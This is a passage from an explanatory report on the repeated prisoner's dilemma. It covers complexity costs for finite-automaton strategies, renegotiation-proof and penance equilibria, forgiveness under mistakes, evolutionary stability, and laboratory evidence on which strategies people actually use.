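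*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) generalizes this reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium can combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or combine the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, but it can't mix outcomes from both pairs.

The kite-shaped region of equilibrium payoffs therefore shrinks to two crossing lines. One runs from 1 each to 3 each. Along the other, which joins (4, 1) and (1, 4), the players take turns exploiting each other in various proportions. The lines cross at 2.5 each, the payoff from strict alternation.

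The model rules out almost the whole region, but infinitely many payoffs remain. Of the five patterns compared in the previous section, only the one with averages of 1.5 and 4 disappears. Players can still cooperate in only one round out of ten. They can also still be unfair. For example, player 1 can exploit player 2 three times as often as the reverse, which gives them 3.75 and 1.25. The outcomes that waste nothing lie along the outer edges of the kite, but only one of them, 3 each, is also on a surviving line. Players who prefer simplicity and waste nothing must therefore share equally, at least in this symmetric game.

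Rubinstein's original paper used a stricter test, under which players may replace their machines at any point in the game. Once both have given the password, they no longer need the states that produced it. Each player drops those states, which also removes the threat of punishment, so mutual cooperation fails the test. Any repeating mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection fails too. In such a mixture, a player can punish cheating only by jumping to another point in the same cycle, and Rubinstein proved that this fails to deter cheating in at least one cooperative round.

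Turn-taking passes the test with two states per player, one for giving (cooperating while the other defects) and one for taking (defecting while the other cooperates). A player stops taking only after the other has given. If the other fails to give, the player keeps defecting, so the taking state is also the punishment. Both players use the taking state in every cycle and can't drop it without loss. Under this test, the best equal payoff is 2.5, from equal turn-taking, and the only other equilibrium payoffs come from unequal turn-taking and constant defection.

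### What complexity costs, and how to count it

Lexicographic preferences are an extreme case, since a player with them would build an enormous machine to gain a cent. Muhammad and Joseph subtract a fixed cost per state from each player's average payoff. With the usual payoffs, their formulas allow lasting mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium as long as the cost per state is at most 1/3. When it is 1/3, the three-state password machine nets 3 − 1 = 2, and constant defection against it also nets 7/3 − 1/3 = 2.

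Strict alternation survives up to a cost of 1 per state, because a player who dropped the second state and always cooperated would average 1.5 instead of 2.5. It tolerates a higher cost than full cooperation and, as the previous section showed, needs less patience, but its average payoff is lower. Above a cost of 2, only constant defection remains. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the true limit in a game like this one is 1, and a computer search of small machines supports the conjecture.

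Any positive cost per state also limits the size of equilibrium machines. At 0.1 per state, no equilibrium machine can have more than 41 states, because even a payoff of 5 in every round wouldn't justify a larger one. There are finitely many machines within that limit, so there are finitely many equilibrium payoffs, though the number can be very large when the cost per state is low.

The collapse to two lines depends on each player knowing which machine the other uses. Hernández and Solan (2010), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, let players choose their machines at random and deducted a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in their machine. As this deduction approaches zero, every payoff inside the original region becomes available again. The players first punish each other, then go through a long sequence of prearranged moves, and finally settle into the pattern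 they want, reusing some of the states from that sequence. Because they choose at random which states to reuse, neither can design a smaller machine that takes advantage of the other's. Hernández and Solan compare this to strangers who exchange threats, make small talk for a long time and then discuss business. They argue that uncertainty about the other player's machine is realistic, since a salesperson meets buyers from many firms, each trained differently.

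The result also depends on how complexity is measured. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Banks and Sundaram (1990) included the transition rules in the measure, only constant defection remained. Under such a measure, a machine that reacts to the other player is more complex than one that doesn't, yet the simpler machine can make the same moves on the expected path of play.

In a game with a known last round, by contrast, a penalty for complexity can help cooperation, because a player who plans to defect at the end needs memory to keep track of the round. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows that if using memory lowers a player's payoff at all, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of a sufficiently long game.

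### Whether people avoid complex strategies

Experiments suggest that people cooperate less when cooperation is complicated. In *Strategic complexity and cooperation* (Jones 2014), subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which either the cooperative or the selfish action depended on a changing state of the game. Complicating the cooperative action made subjects less likely to use cooperative strategies and more likely to use a simpler selfish one. Cooperation also fell when Jones complicated only the selfish action. This made it harder to punish a defector but no harder to cooperate unconditionally, which fits the theory's claim that cooperation depends on a workable threat.

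Subjects with higher standardized test scores were more likely to cooperate, which Jones takes as a sign that they found complex strategies easier to use. The working paper *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found a similar pattern when comparing groups. People who face the same payoffs can therefore differ in how much they cooperate if some find a given strategy harder to carry out.

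But people don't avoid all complexity. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) describes an experiment with a two-state version of the repeated dilemma, in which subjects readily adjusted their behaviour to both the current state and recent events. In the ordinary repeated game, most laboratory subjects choose simple strategies, but these include grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which the theory rules out.

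One possible reason is that people may believe in an unused threat even if the other player does little to maintain it. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects built small automata to explain records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, subjects tended to infer one that punishes. In Rubinstein's model, player 2 exploits player 1 as soon as player 1 drops the hostile state. But a real opponent sees only a long run of cooperation, which looks the same with or without that state, and may well assume that the threat is still there.

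### Evolution and efficient outcomes

Complexity could also matter without any player considering it, if simpler strategies spread through a population whenever they do as well as complicated ones. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, asked which populations of machines could resist newcomers. They concluded that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, are viable. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means the machines cooperate in almost every round.

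To see why, imagine a population that always defects and a few newcomers who use grim trigger. Against a defector, a newcomer loses a little in the first round and then defects, so its long-run average is 1, the same as everyone else's. When two newcomers meet, they earn 3. On average, the newcomers do better and spread. An inefficient population could protect itself by punishing unfamiliar opening moves, but it would rarely use the states that did this, and simpler machines without them could take over. Grim trigger is vulnerable in the same way, because simpler unconditional cooperators can replace it and then fall prey to defectors. Binmore and Samuelson showed that a machine called tat-for-tit can last, since it opens with a defection and so uses its punishment state. (It is in effect a one-round password, so it needs a game in which exploiting a cooperator is less profitable than it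 is here.)

This result depends on a disputed definition of stability. Binmore and Samuelson compared average payoffs across the whole population and used complexity only to break ties. Volij's *In defense of DEFECT* (2001) applied the standard definition, which counts complexity in every encounter. The newcomers are then penalized for an extra state each time they play but benefit from it only when they meet each other, which rarely happens while they are few. Under this definition, constant defection is the only stable strategy. Volij also proved that everyone ends up defecting in a population whose members use machines of limited size and repeatedly choose the best reply to a sample of what others did.

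Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, kept the evolutionary setting but gave states a real cost, and obtained a folk theorem again. Cooper attributed the change to the cost, but Volij argues that it comes from Cooper's weaker definition of stability, which requires only that newcomers gain no advantage and gives a folk theorem under lexicographic costs too. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), by Van Veelen and García, extended Cooper's result to players who discount the future. Van Veelen and García found that constant defection resists any sufficiently small invasion, while cooperative equilibria can fall in stages, when a harmless variant spreads and lets a harmful one invade. Average cooperation over time can range from zero to its level without complexity costs, depending on the size of the costs and the population.

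Even where complexity and evolution favour mutual cooperation, many different norms can produce that outcome. Suppose one population uses a two-round password and another a three-round password. Members of each population average 3 per round among themselves, and both norms survive any cost up to 1/3 per state. When a member of the first population meets a member of the second, both defect twice. In the third round the first cooperates and the second defects, and each treats the other's move as a violation and starts again. They repeat these three rounds for ever, never cooperating at the same time, and average about 0.67 and 2.33 per round respectively.

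## The prisoner's dilemma with mistakes and renegotiation

The punishments in the previous sections work only if players never defect by accident and never talk things over after a defection, but real players do both. Allowing for mistakes and renegotiation rules out many familiar punishments, including grim trigger, but has a much less consistent effect on the payoffs that players can reach.

### Why both players would drop a grim punishment

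Suppose both players use grim trigger and Column defects once. The strategy then has them defect forever, earning 1 each per round. But the game ahead is the same as it was before the defection, so they could still earn 3 each by cooperating. If Column proposes a return to cooperation, Row gains as much by agreeing as Column does. But if both expect to renegotiate this way, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this problem because it only requires that neither player gain by abandoning the punishment alone.

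*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) gives an example with two rounds. In each round, the players get 4 each if they cooperate fully, but either could then get 5 by cheating. The single game also has a good equilibrium that gives them 3 each and a bad one that gives them 1 each. If the players plan to follow full cooperation with the good equilibrium and cheating with the bad one, a player who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if they can talk before the second round, they will choose the good equilibrium whatever happened in the first. Cheating then goes unpunished, so full cooperation is impossible and the players are worse off than if they couldn't renegotiate.

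Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed two tests. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both players would rather switch to the play it prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a defection, both players would rather play as if nobody had defected. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if there is also no history after which both players would do better under another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the weak test independently.

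The weak test compares only what a single equilibrium prescribes after different histories. Constant defection passes because it prescribes the same play after every history, so the players have nothing better within it to switch to.

### Penance

Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the victim profits from the punishment. In a penance strategy, both players cooperate until one defects. The offender then cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender defects during the penance round, the penance starts again.

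A defector gets 5 now, 0 in the next round and 3 from then on, while a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 throughout. The two paths differ only in the first two rounds, so cooperation is at least as good if

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

The offender must also be willing to serve the penance. Serving it yields 0 now and 3 in every later round, a discounted total of 3δ/(1 − δ). Refusing yields 1 now, since both players defect, and postpones the same penance by a round. Serving is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 1, so any offender patient enough to be deterred from the original defection will serve the penance.

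Suppose the offender proposes to start afresh. The victim would get 3 in this round by agreeing and 5 by insisting on the penance, and later rounds are the same either way, so the victim refuses. At δ = 0.9, the penance gives the victim an average of 3.2 and the offender 2.7. This pair lies on the outer edge of the region of possible payoffs, so no other arrangement would be better for both. The strategy therefore passes the strong test as well.

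The threshold is higher than grim trigger's δ of 1/2 because of the length of this penance. With two rounds of penance, it falls to about 0.58, and the harder condition to meet is now the offender's willingness to serve. It falls to 1/2 if the players toss a coin after each round of penance and the offender serves another round on heads. At δ = 1/2, this penance is worth an average of exactly 1 to the offender, the same as permanent mutual defection, while the victim averages 13/3. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, confirm that renegotiation-proof cooperation requires no more patience than subgame-perfect cooperation in this game. They credit the point to Eric van Damme, who had corrected a claim in early versions of their work.

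### Which payoffs survive

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the weak test rules out almost no payoffs. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium in which the punisher always gains from punishing can support any payoffs inside the kite of feasible and individually rational payoffs.

The test does rule out some ways of reaching those payoffs. If both players cooperate in every tenth round and otherwise defect, each averages about 1.2. Just after a cooperative round, both would prefer to skip ahead to the next one, so this schedule fails the test. But they can get the same average by tossing a weighted public coin in each round and cooperating only if it lands heads, which happens one time in ten. Their prospects are the same before every toss, so they gain nothing by skipping ahead. This norm is as wasteful as the schedule,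 but it passes the test when the punishment is penance.

The strong test leaves only the two outer edges of the kite, so it eliminates waste but does not determine how players divide the gains. Of the five patterns compared in the section on the folk theorem, it keeps unbroken cooperation and the unfair norm that gives the players 1.5 and 4, and removes strict turn-taking, the one-in-ten pattern and constant defection. By contrast, a preference for simple strategies removed only the unfair norm.

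The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the victim profits so much from the harshest punishment. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms can share a monopoly profit but compete on price. A firm can hurt its rival only by cutting its own price, which reduces its own profit too. Under the weak test, each firm's minimum share of the monopoly profit is therefore almost a third, because a firm with a smaller share could not be punished enough. If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, the minimum is a ninth. In a version of stone-scissors-paper where both players lose if they match, repetition adds nothing to the payoff of the single game. Even so, *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost every two-player game has an equilibrium that wastes nothing and passes the weak test, if the players are patient.

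Players who can talk might not always behave as these tests assume, because an agreement to forgive might not erase the original norm. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter de Marzo and Geir Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to that norm. In Asheim's version, this can make forgiveness dangerous. After Row agrees to overlook Column's defection, Row can cheat and then invoke the old norm. Row goes unpunished because both players failed to carry out the punishment that norm required, and it doesn't punish simultaneous failures. Foreseeing this, Column may prefer to take the original punishment. A sufficiently influential norm could then support threats that hurt both players.

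The tests are also harder to defend when there are more than two players, because smaller groups can make side agreements. Even so, models of international environmental treaties use them widely. In a many-player dilemma, these models predict more cooperation when contributing is more expensive, and the same number of cooperators whatever the group's size. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* reports an experiment that followed the model's assumptions closely and found very little support for either prediction.

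### Bargaining over the norm itself

Renegotiation-proofness describes what players would not agree to, but not how they reach an agreement. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) models the bargaining as part of the game. In each round, the players can discuss how to continue and pay each other money before they act. They follow any credible agreement they reach. If they fail to agree, what they do next can't depend on who made the last offer or what it was. All equilibria that satisfy these conditions have the same total payoff, which is a much more precise prediction than the folk theorem's.

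But the total can fall short of the maximum even when players are very patient, and it depends on their bargaining power. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) illustrates this with an employer who rewards effort with voluntary bonuses. An employer with more bargaining power can negotiate the promised bonus down after the work is done. The worker expects this and makes less effort, which reduces the total.

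How the players divide the total depends on what they would do if talks failed. In Miller and Watson's theory, they fall back on their most recent agreement. If they have never reached one, the fallback must come from outside the relationship, for example from a social norm. So two pairs with the same payoffs and bargaining power could divide their gains differently if their communities have different norms for people who haven't yet agreed on anything.

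Even binding contracts don't determine how players divide the gains from cooperation. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, let players offer each other enforceable contracts for the rest of the game and found that a folk theorem still applies. They obtained a specific prediction only after allowing that each player might be one of many types committed to a fixed way of bargaining.

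Cooperation is possible even when players start over after every conflict, as long as starting over means low payoffs at first. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study pairs who follow a planned sequence of moves and return to the beginning whenever their moves differ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a stable cooperative sequence must open with at least two rounds of mutual defection, which they call a hazing period. It deters cheating in the same way as the password in the previous section. Longer hazing periods lower payoffs more, but populations that copy successful members reach sequences with longer hazing from a wider range of starting points. If two partners could talk, both would want to skip the hazing, so the sequence fails even the weak test.

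### What one mistake does

Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation between players who never talk. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move once in a hundred rounds. After the first mistake, they take turns retaliating until the next one, about 25 times each on average. If the next mistake is that the player due to retaliate cooperates, both go back to cooperating. If it is that the player due to cooperate defects, both defect until another mistake sends them back to taking turns.

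Each phase lasts about 50 rounds. Over a very long game, the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each averages

(3 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Rarer mistakes make the phases longer but don't change these proportions, so even very careful players cooperate only half the time in the long run.

Generous tit-for-tat escapes from the feud by sometimes forgiving. If it forgives too often, though, cheating pays. Let *q* be the probability that it answers a defection with cooperation, and suppose the opponent is very patient. An opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in the first round. In the next round the opponent gets 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, an expected loss of 3(1 − *q*). The loss covers the gain if

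3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

An opponent who always defects averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which stays below 3 as long as *q* is under 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 is the one that matters. At that rate a feud lasts three rounds on average, including the mistake itself, and with rare mistakes both players average close to 3. Less patient opponents require less generosity. At δ = 0.9 the highest safe rate is about 0.26, and at δ = 2/3 it is zero. (Some learning programs arrive at generous tit-for-tat by themselves, and people also tend to be forgiving when they know that mistakes happen.)

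Win-stay lose-shift needs no randomness. The table shows the moves after Row defects by mistake, with Row's move listed before Column's. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | C, C | C, C |
| Row's mistake | D, C | D, C |
| One round later | C, D | D, D |
| Two rounds later | D, C | C, C |
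| Three rounds later | C, D | C, C |

Under win-stay lose-shift, Row repeats the defection because the mistake earned 5, and Column switches to defecting because it got 0. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported that this rule did better than tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations with many randomizing strategies.

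With these payoffs, however, the same rule fails to deter deliberate defection. If Row defects, it collects 5 + 1 = 6 over the two rounds before cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation would also yield 6, but defecting brings the larger payoff first, so it is profitable at any δ below 1. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) states the general condition that twice the payoff from mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator and from mutual defection. Here both sides equal 6, so the condition fails. The rule can deter defection if the return to cooperation is slower. For example, if a public coin sends the players back to cooperation only two times in three after each round of mutual defection, the rule deters defection once δ reaches 3/4.

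Mistakes are more damaging in a large community than between two regular partners. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky allow for mistakes and require that two people who meet never play one equilibrium when both would prefer another, a condition similar to renegotiation-proofness. The best arrangement is a more tolerant form of the contagion described in the section on the folk theorem. Its benefits still shrink faster than those of a fixed partnership as mistakes become more common or defection more tempting, so community enforcement works best when the stakes are low.

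### Mistakes and evolution

Mistakes can also help a population escape from a wasteful norm. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, showed that rare mistakes and evolution together favour efficient play in the prisoner's dilemma. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains the argument with a population whose members all cooperate in one round and all defect in the next. Once anyone breaks this pattern, they defect forever. They each earn 3 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, for an average of 2. If nobody makes mistakes, no newcomer can do better, because breaking the pattern leads to permanent defection.

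Mistakes eventually break the pattern anyway. Suppose newcomers respond to the break by cooperating once as a signal, and keep cooperating only if the other player did the same. Against the old strategy, a newcomer gives up a little in one round and then earns 1 like everyone else. Two newcomers who meet earn 3 from then on. If players are patient, the newcomers do better overall and spread. A similar signal can undermine any strategy that wastes a significant part of the possible gains, so only strategies that earn close to 3 are stable. A norm that gave 4 to whichever player was lucky early on and 1.5 to the other would average 2.75, and would be vulnerable too.

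The result depends on the game. Maskin also describes a game in which a population can stay at a norm that gives each player 2, although the two players could get a total of 5. The punishment for leaving this norm gives one player 4 and the other 1. This is already the highest possible total, so newcomers can't improve on it after a mistake.

"Stable" here means only that no newcomer does better than the residents. Newcomers that do equally well can still spread, which can allow other strategies to invade. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that in the repeated dilemma without mistakes, no pure strategy can resist every combination of newcomers if the future matters enough. Suppose everyone uses tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators also earn 3, so their numbers can grow by chance. A constant defector averages about 5 against unconditional cooperators and 1 against tit-for-tat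 players, so it does better than both once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that when the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium, including constant defection, has such a path out. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent behaves exactly like constant defection. If it becomes common, newcomers who open with cooperation can do well. In simulations described in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (also by García and van Veelen), these two-step invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500. Over a long enough run, a population passes through many levels of cooperation, so two populations observed at the same time may be at different levels.

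Mistakes partly close these paths because they trigger punishments, which puts strategies that lack a punishment at a disadvantage. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense if mistakes are rare and the benefit of receiving help is large enough compared with the cost of giving it.

### The same payoff from different punishments

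Mistakes and renegotiation pose different problems, and few of the usual strategies handle both. The averages in the table are for a very long game with rare mistakes.

| Response to a defection | Lowest δ that deters defection | Would both players rather skip the punishment? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/2 | Yes | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | Yes | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving at the highest safe rate | Anything above 2/3 | No, the victim is indifferent | Close to 3 |
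| Win-stay lose-shift | None below 1 | Yes | Close to 3 |
| One round of penance | 2/3 | No, the victim gains from it | Close to 3 |

Penance does best here, and it also compensates the victim. Over the mistake and the penance, each player gets 5 instead of 6. Under win-stay lose-shift, the player who made the mistake loses nothing and the other player gets 1 instead of 6. But penance works only if both players know who was at fault and agree on what the offender owes.

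Suppose Row comes from a community that requires one round of penance and Column from one that requires two. Both norms are equilibria when δ is at least 2/3, both pass the strong test, and the two players cooperate until Row defects by mistake. Row serves one round of penance and expects cooperation to resume. Column defects for a second round, which Row sees as a new offence and punishes, and Column sees that punishment as a new offence. Five rounds after the mistake, both are defecting while each waits for the other to atone, and they earn 1 a round until someone makes another mistake.

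The best form of forgiveness also depends on details that have little to do with the gains from cooperation, such as whether players move at the same time. When they take turns, win-stay lose-shift no longer repairs mistakes. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that every stable cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round must then forgive at random, and that none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated this version of the game with all strategies of one or two states. Populations ended in constant defection, grim trigger or a mixture led by a strategy that retaliates but soon offers to cooperate again, depending on where they started.

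## The prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory

Even with the extra requirements of the last two sections, the theory allows patient players many equilibria. Experiments show which ones people reach when they play for money.

### Games that end at random

Experimenters can't run an endless game, so they end games at random. After each round, a computer stops the game with probability 1 − δ. The players know δ but not when the game will stop, so they can't reason backwards from a known last round. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. If the experimenter pays for every round and players care only about their expected earnings, they face the same incentives as in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor δ. Roth and Murnighan introduced this method in 1978.

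Subjects seem to understand random endings fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, report that when Dal Bó asked people how long a game would last on average, 71% gave the exact answer at δ = 1/2 and 56% at δ = 3/4. Dal Bó and Fréchette also find no sign that cooperation collapses late in a session, as it does in the last round of a game of known length. Such a collapse would occur if subjects reasoned backwards from the end of the session, which some critics say they could do because they know it has to end some time.

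Roth and Murnighan found that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased cooperation in the first round only from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played just one repeated game at each δ. Later experimenters had people play many repeated games, called matches, each with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers of this kind, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They estimated that with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, the same increase in δ adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first match, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. People learn to defect when δ is low and to cooperate when it is high.

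### Risk dominance

To compare experiments with different payoffs, researchers rescale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the cooperator gets −*l*, so *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and *l* is the loss from cooperating alone. In the game used throughout this report, subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 2, 1, 0 and −1/2, so *g* = 1 and *l* = 1/2. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), which is again 1/2.

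This threshold doesn't depend on *l*, because it assumes that each player is certain the other will start by cooperating. Real players are seldom certain, and have to consider what they will lose if they are wrong. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one whose strategy is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to play either. Suppose a player is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection. Over the whole game, the rescaled payoffs are:

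| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −*l* |
| **Always defect** | 1 + *g* | 0 |

If the partner is equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger is at least as good when

½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½*l* ≥ ½(1 + *g*).

Multiplying by 2 gives 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g* + *l*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ δ* = (*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*).

In the shared game, δ* is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with no idea what the partner will do is better off defecting.

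The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match, averaged separately over the treatments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data that met each condition and those that did not.

| Treatments | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
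| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Cooperation rarely lasts when it isn't an equilibrium, but even when it is, almost half the subjects defect in the first round of their fifteenth match. This undermines the common assumption in economics that players will coordinate on the best available equilibrium. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that it is about as rare as in games played once.

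Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Three of the treatments had a δ of 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in all of them. By the seventh match, 86% of subjects cooperated in one, but only 30% and 35% in the others. A finer measure of strategic risk helps explain the difference. Instead of fixing the partner's chance of cooperating at one half, we can ask how high it must be for grim trigger to be worthwhile. The answer is

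(1 − δ)*l* / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + *g* − *l*)].

It was about 5% in the first of these treatments, and 29% and 35% in the other two. Cooperation becomes very common only when it requires very little trust. In the shared game, the required chance is 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9.

Talking to the partner reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the threshold δ for any degree of confidence in the partner. In the shared game, a player who is 80% sure that the partner will use grim trigger needs a δ of only about 0.53. In Andres's experiment, people who could chat cooperated more, but a larger loss from a partner's defection still discouraged them. If talk had made them certain of their partners, the size of that loss wouldn't have mattered.

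Tit-for-tat and the penance strategy from the previous section earn the same payoffs as grim trigger when each plays against a copy of itself or a constant defector, so δ* is the same for all three. Risk dominance can therefore help predict whether a group will cooperate, but not which norm it will use.

### Asking people for their strategies

Choices alone reveal little about strategies. If two people cooperate in every round, an observer never learns how either would have responded to a defection. One solution is to ask them. In an experiment with 672 subjects, published in 2019, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people write down plans that would eventually play for them. A plan specified a move for the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which allows 32 strategies. (Some subjects could also choose strategies with longer memories.)

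The experiment had three phases. Subjects first played round by round. They then wrote plans but could still depart from them. In the last phase, the computer carried out the plans and subjects could no longer intervene, so a badly designed plan cost them money.

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette gives the percentage of subjects who chose each of the main strategies. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. The last column gives the total for these four strategies.

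| δ | *g* | *l* | Status of cooperation | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Not an equilibrium | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 78 |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 79 |
| 0.90 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Risk dominant | 14 | 17 | 39 | 7 | 77 |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Risk dominant | 22 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 53 |
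| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.57 | Risk dominant | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 | 83 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | Risk dominant | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 77 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, although cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second. Constant defection becomes much less common once cooperation is risk dominant. But those who cooperate don't all choose the same strategy. Grim trigger is more common when defection is barely tempting, and tit-for-tat is more common when defection is very tempting and δ is high.

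These choices fit poorly with the refinements discussed earlier. Many people choose tit-for-tat, whose threat isn't credible, or grim trigger, which both players would want to renegotiate. Few choose win-stay lose-shift, even though it does well in evolutionary simulations. Unconditional cooperation never exceeds 8% in these treatments, so most people who cooperate are prepared to punish.

### Whether people randomize

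Researchers can also estimate strategies from ordinary play. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's method, the researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each subject follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. The researcher then finds the share of subjects using each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed choices most likely. The results depend heavily on the list. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that one team estimated that 55% of subjects used tit-for-tat, while another, using data from the same treatment, estimated that 90% used a randomizing strategy called semi-grim.

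A semi-grim player usually cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and usually defects if both defected. If only one cooperated, the player randomizes, with about the same chance of cooperating whichever player it was. In an early version, the probabilities of cooperating in these three cases were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, defects after being exploited and cooperates after exploiting the other player.

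Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue for semi-grim using almost 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. They sort subjects into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator play semi-grim after the first round, but they differ in how likely they are to cooperate in the first. This simple description fitted the data better than any of about 10⁴⁶ combinations of non-randomizing strategies. There are so many combinations because the mix of strategies could differ in each of the 32 treatments. The cooperators' behaviour varied little between experiments, while the proportions of the three types changed predictably with δ and the payoffs.

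Their most direct evidence comes from rounds in which a subject has just cooperated and the partner has defected. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and constant defection all prescribe defection next, yet experienced subjects cooperated about a third of the time. Of the 448 experienced subjects who had been in this position at least five times, only 141 made choices that differed significantly from tosses of a fair coin. But the test is weak, because with only five observations it can't distinguish someone who nearly always retaliates but makes one mistake from someone choosing at random.

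Dal Bó and Fréchette had already replied to an earlier version of the argument. They found that, excluding the first four matches and single-round matches, one of five simple deterministic strategies fit every choice a subject made in a match in 84% of cases. Backhaus and Breitmoser answer that this allows a subject to use a different strategy in each match, and that nobody could have predicted which one. Long runs of mutual cooperation or mutual defection also fit both theories, so many of these perfect fits don't favor either one.

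Romero and Rosokha let 124 subjects set a percentage chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes, which allowed more than ten billion strategies. The subjects played at δ = 0.95, first by hand and later through plans they couldn't change for 20 matches at a time. In the final stage, 67% of the plans involved real randomness. Of the 39 that involved none, 37 were exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection.

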